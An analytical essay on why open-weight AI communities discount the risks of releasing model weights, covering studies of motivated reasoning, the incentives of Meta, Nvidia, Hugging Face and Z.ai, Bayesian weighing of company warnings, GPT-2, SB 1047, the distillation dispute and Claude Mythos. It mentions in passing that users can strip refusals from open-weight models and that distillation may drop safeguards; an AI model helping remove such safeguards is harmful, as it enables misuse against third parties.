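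Each participant saw one of four versions, two about a cream for skin rashes and two about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version for each topic, the correct answer was that the cream or ban worked. The other version had the same numbers but with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that it backfired.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. With the skin cream, the most numerate tenth were right 75% of the time, and party made no real difference. With the handgun ban, that tenth were right only 57% of the time. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill only on results they dislike at first glance, so greater numeracy makes polarisation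 worse.

That conclusion has not held up well, though it would be convenient for anyone who wants to explain why so many technically able people dismiss a risk. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one successful earlier replication, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of those researchers accepted as representative. They tested five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxation.

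More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite of the original finding, but not to a statistically significant degree. Identity still had an effect, as people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result favoured their side, or about 8 points after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* reports a similar result, with a bias towards congenial answers that did not depend on numerical skill.

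None of these experiments studied AI developers. They give some reason to expect that people, including clever ones, lean towards their group's preferred reading of the evidence, but no good reason to think that engineers lean further because they are good at mathematics. They also can't show whether a particular member's view of open weights came about in this way. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of identity. The American public isn't divided over antibiotics, for example. Anyone applying their theory to open-weight models needs to show that release has become such a symbol, and so far the evidence for that consists of vocabulary and interviews.

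Researchers could test whether identity distorts the reading of risk by showing half of a group of open-weight developers a table in which fraud rose after a model's release, and the other half the same table with the headings swapped, so that fraud fell. They would then compare how many in each half read the table correctly. They should run the same test on AI safety researchers, who would lose standing with their colleagues and employers by concluding that the danger was small, because any distortion probably affects both groups.

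In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were also about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the result matched what they already believed. Among open-weight developers, prior belief and identity would usually favor the same conclusion, so an observer would struggle to tell their effects apart. Doubting a surprising result because it conflicts with long experience can be good reasoning if that experience is relevant to the question.

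### Source code and weights

Members of these communities can reply that they trust openness because it has worked. Publishing a program's code sometimes helps attackers find its weaknesses, but it also lets thousands of other people find and repair them. Stallman has supported efforts to persuade armies to use free software, because armies can check it for back doors. One of the deepfake developers described a closed program, based on the same original code as their own, whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it to exploit the computers of anyone who installed it. In an open program, somebody could have spotted the miner by reading the code. If members value openness because of experience like this, they may be defending it on the basis of its good record, and their identity may play no part.

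The record is real, but it mainly concerns one kind of harm. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how a program is built, such as a bug or a hidden cryptocurrency miner, from harms that come from how people use it. Openness helps with flaws in the program because outsiders can find the faulty lines and see who wrote them. It offers no comparable help to a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video, because the program that made the video worked as intended and publishing its code doesn't reveal how people use it.

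Model weights resemble source code in that people can freely copy and alter both. Weights also meet, at least in part, the GNU Project's definition of source code as the form of a program that people prefer to work on when they change it. A hobbyist who wants a model to write better Italian starts from the weights, and so would the company that trained it.

A programmer can read a suspicious line of source code and work out its effect, but nobody can work out what a model will do by reading 20 billion weights. Researchers have identified some of the mechanisms inside models, as Arditi and his colleagues did with refusals, but they are far from being able to check a whole model for hidden behaviour. In this respect weights are more like deliberately obscured code, which the GNU Project does not count as source code. Publishing the training data and code as well would help, though Paris and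 colleagues point out that few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

Repairs also work differently for open models than for open programs. When a maintainer fixes a security hole in a program, users have good reason to install the new version because the hole endangers them. A fraudster has no such reason to switch to a safer version of a model, since the old version is more useful for fraud.

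Stallman's advice that developers should control misuse by choosing which functions to include is also harder to follow with a language model. A developer adds features to a text editor one at a time, but a company that trains a large model aims for general ability and learns much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Filtering the training data gives the company some control, but it is difficult to remove dangerous knowledge of computer security without also removing what defenders need. Paris and colleagues argue more broadly that misuse is a central risk of open AI models but a less common worry with traditional software.

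Open-source software's good record supports some of members' beliefs better than others. It applies almost unchanged to programs such as llama.cpp, which many hobbyists use to run their models, because their source code is ordinary software that anyone can inspect. It also supports members' preference for tools that no company can withdraw. It provides much less evidence about whether a stranger will use a model's weights to hurt someone, though a member could mistakenly apply it to that question without any wish to protect the group.

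## What contributors, companies and platforms gain from release

Many of the people who judge the risk of publishing model weights also benefit from such releases. This gives them a reason to prefer the conclusion that the risk is low, though it doesn't make their judgement wrong.

The rewards of releasing a model can affect how even honest people judge the risks. A developer who has spent a month training a small model to find bugs in websites might ask herself, before uploading it, whether it would help a criminal. If she decides that criminals already have better tools, she can publish immediately, but if she isn't sure, she has to find someone to test it. That could take weeks, and by then a rival may have published something better. She will probably need less evidence to accept the reassuring answer than the worrying one. Once the model is out, she can read the thank-you messages but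 will most likely never hear about any misuse, so she can sincerely say that in her experience publishing models does good and no harm.

### Reputation, jobs and free tools

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects about why they build the models. The projects included EleutherAI, Meta's Llama and a volunteer effort to build a Polish model. The researchers chose mature projects, "beyond hobby-level", so the findings apply better to organised developers than to people who tinker at home. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face.

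Interviewees repeatedly mentioned recognition as a benefit of release. One said that open-source communities and laboratories release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative" about who is doing the best work. This interviewee had worked on BigScience, a project in which Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers to build the BLOOM model. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, similarly said that if a company keeps its model to itself, "no one will know how good your model is."

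Recognition for open work can help contributors' careers. A member of Masakhane, a group that builds language technology for African languages, said that openness gets academics' work used and cited, which their careers depend on. A Beijing research institute said its open releases helped it recruit people who might otherwise have gone to industry. BigScience volunteers later took code and techniques from the project to companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

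Other motives were less self-interested. The National Library of Norway publishes what it can because taxpayers fund it, and several projects wanted decent models for languages that the big companies had neglected. These motives can influence a judgement of risk too, since someone who has spent two years building a model for Thai speakers has good reason to hope that publishing it is safe. This link is an inference, because Linåker and colleagues asked about motives and not about danger.

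Developers also have a reason to release quickly. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face users crowd around a model when it comes out and soon move on to a newer one. A developer who spends two months on safety tests may therefore reach a much smaller audience. The developer bears that loss immediately, even though the tests mostly benefit other people.

Hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA get smaller versions of the same rewards. The makers of Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning models with less computing power, first posted the library there and later posted guides and warnings about common mistakes. Members came to treat them as the forum's experts on fine-tuning, and the makers now host question-and-answer sessions. Members with powerful graphics cards shrink new models for other members, who sometimes trust these copies more than the developer's own. One programmer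 published a phone app for running small models and later released its code on a commenter's advice. Other people then contributed features and a Chinese translation.

Most members don't publish anything and gain only free models, but that still gives them a stake in whether releases continue. If a law banned publishing weights, they would keep the models they had already downloaded but lose access to new ones.

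None of this research measured whether people who gain more from releasing models see less risk in it. A study could ask developers whose income depends on open models, and equally skilled developers whose income doesn't, to estimate the harm from the same release. But a difference between the groups wouldn't prove that income had changed anyone's mind, because developers who thought release was dangerous might have avoided jobs that depend on it.

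### How a company can profit from a free model

A company that gives its model away gains users who do useful work for it. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explaining that the company published Llama because the more people use it, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". A Meta employee told them that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and had published about 60,000 retrained versions. The people who made those versions learned to work with Meta's technology, and some fixed problems that Meta would otherwise have had to fix itself.

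A developer can also sell access to a model whose weights are free. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so most customers pay someone to run it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai charges $18 to $168 a month for coding subscriptions and also bills by the token. Other companies may run the published weights and compete with Z.ai on price, but Z.ai gets the publicity first.

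Companies that sell something other than models may gain even more. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company can exploit this by turning its product's complement into a commodity, a product that many suppliers offer in much the same form, so that competition pushes the price down towards cost. This strategy is usually called commoditising the complement.

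In a hypothetical market, 100 firms want an AI system to process their invoices, and the value they place on it is spread evenly from almost nothing to $100,000. Each system needs a set of chips, which a chip company makes for $20,000 and sells for $30,000, and a closed model, for which the developer charges $50,000. At $80,000 for both, only the 20 firms that value the system most will buy it. The chip company earns $10,000 from each, or $200,000 in total.

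Now somebody publishes an equally good model for free. The system costs $30,000, so 70 firms buy it and the chip seller earns $700,000. Because customers no longer have to pay for a model, the chip seller can then raise its price. When the system costs $60,000, the chip seller keeps 40 customers and earns $1.6 million, or $40,000 on each. Customers pay less than before, while the chip seller earns eight times as much, mostly at the expense of the company that used to sell the model. The chip seller could spend up to $1.4 million on building the free model itself and be no worse off than at the start.

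Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, applies this reasoning to Nvidia in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. He estimates that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, account for about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and some of its biggest customers are designing their own chips. Cheaper models would bring in new customers and leave more of the money with the chipmaker. Nvidia also releases open models and data itself, and Huang calls it the largest contributor of both on Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets.

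Nvidia also sells enormous numbers of chips to closed companies, though, so it doesn't need them to fail. One Hugging Face user argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic collapsed tomorrow, Nvidia would collapse with them. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is a fair objection to the idea that a chip seller must side with open models. Nvidia probably does best when both kinds of developer compete and both need its hardware.

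The invented example leaves out the people the model might harm. If a fraudster uses the free model to steal $3 million from pensioners, the chip seller's profit is still $1.6 million. The seller would have the same commercial reason to support release whether the risk was negligible or severe, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about the risk from its support. Lawsuits or new regulation could make a company bear some of the cost, but only if somebody could trace the harm to a particular model and hold its publisher responsible.

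### Meta closes its models, then opens them again

Meta has changed course on releasing models twice, so its decisions can be used to test whether it acted on principle or strategy. Leaders who published models because they thought openness was right should have kept doing so when it became inconvenient, while releases driven by commercial interests should track the company's market position.

Meta launched Llama in February 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. Meta's rivals earned more from selling access, but releasing Llama gave the company influence over how other developers worked. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI. Fortune (2025) read this as a sign that Meta might soon open-source less.

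By then Meta also had commercial reasons to reconsider open releases. Critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained benchmark answers, and Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and reorganised its laboratories. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model since the reorganisation, without releasing the weights. The decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

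Four months later, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. The same day, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier, and interprets the new policy as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

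Zuckerberg himself made a version of the comparative claim. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that other people discuss. He also wrote that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. A chief executive whose company isn't leading will find it easy to believe that no company should get too far ahead.

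This history rules out the idea that Meta publishes its models on principle, regardless of circumstances. It also casts doubt on the explanation Meta gave in 2025. The models of August 2026 were more capable than those of a year earlier, so Meta should have become more cautious if capability alone determined the risk.

By mid-2026, anyone could download Kimi K3 or one of Z.ai's models. These Chinese releases reduced the added risk of publishing Muse Spark, which is a respectable reason for Meta to change course. They also made publishing it more commercially attractive, because Meta could present itself as the American alternative. The timing fits both explanations. Axios had also reported in April that Meta intended to go back to publishing some models, so the closed launch may have been a first stage rather than a decision to stop publishing models.

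Meta also treated publishing weights as carrying some risk. When it released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026, it said that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had given the model additional safety training for that reason. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) adds that the model met the thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Zuckerberg had promised in August that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The licence limits commercial use, and Meta sells access to its models through its own interface. The safety training must have cost something, so concern about risk may have affected how Meta published the model even if commercial interest decided whether it did.

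### Hugging Face and its buyer

Hugging Face benefits from a high volume of uploads and downloads rather than from the success of any particular model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had said it was nearing profitability when Nvidia agreed to buy it. Its dependence on volume gives it a reason to judge doubtful models leniently. Each removal annoys an uploader and sends some users elsewhere, while the harm it prevents is invisible and would have happened off the platform.

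Hugging Face's founders apparently turned down money in 2025 to keep the company neutral. The Financial Times reported that they refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia, at a $7 billion valuation, because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to stay independent. In September 2026 they agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company for $12.93 billion. *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive, would not confirm the earlier offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

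Delangue said that Hugging Face had turned down many offers, but that "this summer the planets aligned" and he had become convinced that Nvidia was the right owner for it. Huang writes that Delangue approached him. Delangue wants the platform to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years and thinks Nvidia's support will help. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told Axios that the platform probably needed a richer owner to expand.

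The founders' two decisions, one at $7 billion and the other at $13 billion, concerned independence from Nvidia, and neither involved giving up open release. Both men had publicly supported open weights before the sale, and both had signed the open letter of July 2026 that urged the American government to support them. The sale probably strengthens that existing support for open release, because it gives Hugging Face an owner with its own commercial reason to want models published.

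Users objected to Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia because they feared the platform would lose its neutrality. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, NitrAI argued that open AI could not depend on the goodwill of a trillion-dollar company, and valued the site as a neutral place to test models on any maker's chips. NitrAI also has an interest in the matter, because it has started to build a rival registry that distributes models by torrent. Other users expected Nvidia to slow down free downloads, introduce advertising and push paid services. One said that a model's weights were too large to host at reasonable cost anywhere else. The US Justice Department has since asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

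Nvidia has promised that developers will not have to use its chips. It has good reason to keep that promise, since developers might otherwise leave. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, still expects a subtler bias. He told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers library acts as a gatekeeper for new models, and that Nvidia's ownership will give the people who run it a reason to favour Nvidia's hardware. He said this would happen because of how ownership works, "not because of a conspiracy theory".

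Hartford's argument applies equally to decisions about risk. If an owner's interests can influence which chips a library supports best, without anyone giving an improper order, they can also influence which models a platform considers too dangerous to host. The users who objected to the sale worried that a commercial interest might make the platform less open. An interest in keeping it open could also affect the platform's judgement, but members have less reason to look for that.

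Hartford also complained that Hugging Face had never found a way for people like him to earn money from their models. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich," he said. He does have a reputation, and he is chief scientist at one AI company and the founder of another, though Forlini doesn't report whether Dolphin led to either position. Many other contributors have received neither money nor a job, while the models they uploaded helped make the platform worth nearly $13 billion. If they think publishing models is safe, it can't be because Hugging Face pays them.

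### Where the explanation fits badly

Financial gain alone does not explain well why unpaid contributors believe that releasing models carries little risk. It explains the belief even less well among hobbyists, many of whom have spent money on graphics cards and will never get it back. Yet Lee and colleagues found this belief on r/LocalLLaMA.

Counting free tools, status and enjoyment as rewards can save the incentive explanation. This is reasonable up to a point, since losing a hobby is a real loss. But if anything a person values counts as an incentive, the explanation fits whatever people believe and can't be proved wrong. To be useful, it has to predict who should see more danger. It might predict that members who could easily switch to a closed model worry more about open release than members who need to keep patients' records on their own machines. If the two groups gave the same answers,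 practical benefit would be a poor explanation of either group's views.

Some supporters of open models even oppose companies that gain from releasing them. Fight for the Future, an American campaign group, says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, so a wish to see Meta prosper cannot explain its position. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Fight for the Future (2026) said it "unfortunately" had to agree with him about open source. It thinks open AI is vital for preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything. The group therefore supports the comparative claim, though it may or may not also think that each release adds little risk.

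Z.ai is a harder case because it has a strong commercial interest in publishing its models, yet it announced that one of them might be dangerous. In August 2026, it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would have access to the model's security abilities, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

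Z.ai did not publish on the first day, and its announcement is evidence that a company can profit from open weights and still take their dangers seriously enough to acknowledge them in public. The announcement also contradicts the simplest form of the belief that release carries little risk, because a developer that thought publishing added no danger would have had nothing to test for.

Z.ai gave up little by delaying the release, however. It was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its subscriptions and API, and for two weeks no other company could run the model and undercut its prices. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. OpenAI and Anthropic,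 by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work, and they haven't set a date for lifting the requirement.

Z.ai's two-week delay may be long enough to find an obvious fault in a model's safeguards, but it gives volunteers very little time to repair the software that the model can attack. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Delaying for six months, or stating in advance what test result would persuade it not to publish, would have been better evidence of the company's priorities, because either could have driven customers away.

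## Why warnings from the large AI companies are discounted

Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 also advertised the model. Many people in open-source AI communities see warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic the same way, since both companies sell closed models and could gain customers if governments restricted open ones. When such a company calls a model dangerous, they suspect it wants publicity or favourable rules, and they barely change their estimate of the risk. This can be reasonable, depending on how often the company would also raise the alarm about a safe model.

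### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. If a release has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the odds are 1 to 9, or one chance of danger for every nine of safety. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (chance of a warning if the release is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is safe)

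Suppose a forum member thinks a model release has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A source she trusts warns about 90% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones, so its warning is 9 times as likely if the release is dangerous. That warning moves her odds from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%. She thinks a certain AI company would also warn about 90% of dangerous releases, but about 80% of safe ones too. The company's warning is then only 1.125 times as likely if the release is dangerous, so it moves her from 10% to about 11%. If she is right about the 80%, she is correct to barely react to the company's alarming announcement.

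Some people trust the companies even less. In June 2026, a commenter in AbuAssar's thread *GPT-2* (2026), on the technology forum Hacker News, called a recent declaration of danger a marketing gimmick. Another asked what kind of message would seem genuine, and a third replied that it was "almost impossible". If a company would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the company were more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one, so "they say it's dangerous, so it must be hype" is usually a mistake.

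The distrustful member should also take the company's silence into account. By her own figures, the company stays quiet about 20% of safe releases and 10% of dangerous ones, so when it gives no warning, she should lower her estimate of the risk that the release is dangerous from 10% to about 5%.

Suppose that, after the company's warning, a tester with nothing to sell examines the same model and also reports a danger. If this tester is as reliable as the trusted source, the member should raise her estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 11% to about 53%. If she assumes that the tester, like the company, would warn about 80% of safe models, she raises it only to 12%. The error to look for in communities that distrust AI companies is extending justified distrust of a seller to everyone who reports the same danger, including people who would lose nothing by finding the model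 safe.

Some testers are more independent than others. A tester who only repeats the company's measurements adds almost nothing, because if the company is wrong, the tester will be wrong too. A tester who depends on the company for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one whose funding depends on public alarm has a reason to find something alarming. How much to discount each tester's findings should depend on that tester's record.

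Most people would base an estimate like the member's 80% on past warnings that were not followed by harm. But the calculation also needs the safe releases that came without a warning, which people tend to forget, and it requires a judgement about why no harm followed each warning. If the model couldn't do the harm, the warning was false and counts against the company. If the warning was early, the company misjudged the timing but could be right about a later model. If precautions prevented the harm, its absence is no reason to distrust the company.

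### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published in February 2019, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the model's weights because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. At first it released only a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out that November.

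Researchers who worked on language were mostly unimpressed by GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought they were missing the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build a copy. He therefore thought withholding GPT-2 would give people a couple of months to prepare and keep it from small organisations, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could still build its own. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should publish it.

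OpenAI soon knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. When OpenAI released its own full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size.

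Precautions probably don't explain much of this quiet outcome, since five other groups also had the model, although some of them released theirs in stages too. OpenAI's warning looks largely false about GPT-2, but early about machines that write convincing text. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems became more reliable and coherent, and even Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, accepts that criminals use today's models.

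OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was also milder than people remember. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus calls the announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release" post, but the announcement doesn't contain that phrase. OpenAI described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". People who count the warning as a confident false alarm overestimate how often the company raises them.

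Marcus has a better point about the people involved. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the post and later helped found Anthropic. Marcus accuses them of using the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." This gives community members who discount OpenAI's warnings a reason to discount Anthropic's too.

### SB 1047 and the charge of regulatory capture

The dispute over warnings became a dispute over law in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its final text required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. This partly answered the "kill switch" objection on r/LocalLLaMA, though developers would still have had to worry about liability for what other people did with the weights.

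Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it provides no evidence about its supporters' warnings of disasters from future models or its opponents' warnings that it would cripple open-source AI. The bill also fits poorly with the view that big AI companies write safety laws for their own benefit. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

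David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, singled out Anthropic. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. In July 2026, Anthropic had not signed that month's open letter supporting open weights, even after OpenAI and Google had signed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, Sacks wrote, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, said the company was reluctant because open weights compete with its business.

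The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. A safety test costs about the same whoever pays for it. A $2 million test would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its annual revenue, which was running at $7 billion in October 2025, but it might use up a university group's whole budget. A rule that requires every developer to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model also puts open developers at a disadvantage, because only closed developers can comply with it. A large company could therefore support such a rule out of real concern and still benefit from it.

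Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei gave a more specific answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). SB 53, a California law which Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt.

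In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya called a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but thought AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

For most people on r/LocalLLaMA, the exemption is a good answer to the charge of capture. A hobbyist who retrains a small model at home is unlikely to be affected by a law that applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, or by tests required only for the most capable models. The exemption is a weaker answer for the companies whose models the hobbyist downloads. A realistic test of an open model has to assume that users will remove its refusals, so the model could fail where an equally capable closed model passes. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers will also reach any fixed level of capability. Whether stopping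 those releases would be capture or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous the models are, which the charge of capture does not settle.

The people who accuse the large companies of self-interest have interests too. Venture capitalists who invest in startups do better when regulation is light, so a forum member who discounts Amodei's claims should, to be consistent, also discount Sacks's. The closed companies also don't always want the same laws. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and penalized companies that failed to comply, and that OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

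### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might give a strong model 100,000 programming problems, collect its worked answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. This costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three had gone through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or roughly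 1%. In some of these, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

Anthropic presented this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would multiply the danger. It also argued that the Chinese companies' fast progress depended a good deal on American models, so people were wrong to take it as proof that American limits on chip exports had failed.

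The announcement was widely debated on r/LocalLLaMA. AI Signal (2026), a digest of forum threads, lists one thread about it with a score of 4,227 (roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against). A poster whose thread scored 617 argued that Anthropic didn't care about distillation and wanted to counter the good reputation of Chinese open models. The poster also argued that distillation was common practice and that the Chinese companies had paid for what they used. A commenter quoted on the blog hsu.cy wrote that Anthropic had been "the loudest in pushing for regulatory capture" and that its real audience was the regulators.

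These members were at least partly right about the audience. In its post, Anthropic calls on policymakers to act and says that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. The Next Web reports that by the summer the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling a later Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, and the Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Axios, supporters of open models feared that a crackdown on distillation would also affect models that companies had developed independently.

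A motive for making an accusation doesn't show that it is false, though. Paying for the exchanges is also no defence against the charge of using fraudulent accounts to get them. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It described these records but didn't publish them, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust. They have good reason to want independent confirmation, but the lack of published records doesn't justify assuming that nothing happened.

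The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that AI companies had themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, so they needed to explain more fully why they complained about others taking their models' outputs without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Mishcon de Reya's objection is ethically fair, but it has no bearing on how capable or dangerous a distilled model is.

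Anthropic's safety claim is a prediction, and the company named no case in which a distilled model had caused harm. The loss of Claude's safeguards matters less than Anthropic suggested, at least once the weights are public, because users can remove the refusals from any open-weight model. Distillation mainly adds ability. If it works as well as Anthropic says, developers can copy a closed model's skills without access to its weights, and each new closed model helps its open rivals catch up. A forum member could use this to argue that closed release limits risk less than its supporters think.

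### Models that change without notice

The distillation post gave some readers a new reason to avoid hosted models altogether. Anthropic had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and people in a thread that scored 506 took this as a sign of how closely the company could watch its customers. Two months later, AI Signal listed a thread titled "Anthropic admits to have made hosted models more stupid", which scored 1,264. According to the digest, the thread followed Anthropic's report on its own mistakes, and members objected that a provider could lower a model's reasoning effort or clear its working context without telling anyone.

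Lee and colleagues had already found similar complaints from before 2025. Besides the member whose workflows broke after updates, another described getting wildly different results from the same prompt on the same service. Some variation is normal, because language models usually pick each word partly at random, but customers can't tell this variation from the effects of a change the company has made.

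None of this concerns dangerous models, so it strictly shouldn't affect estimates of how often a company warns about safe ones, because a firm can be careless about telling customers of changes but careful in its safety tests. But most people keep a single impression of how honest a company is, and for someone who uses a model every day, a fault the company admitted only afterwards is far more vivid than a safety report. The experience is a sound reason to run models at home, but only a weak reason to think publishing weights is harmless.

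### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the fallout if such abilities spread "could be severe". The company gave access to 11 partner organisations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model so that they could find and repair flaws first.

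People did not have to trust Anthropic to believe parts of this warning. The company described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers had already fixed it. For flaws that were still open, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document. Once a flaw is fixed, the company can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document was written before the announcement.

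A month later, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that security professionals were much calmer than governments. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought that what people knew about its use in practice didn't justify the reaction. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and repairing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that criminals already carried out ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

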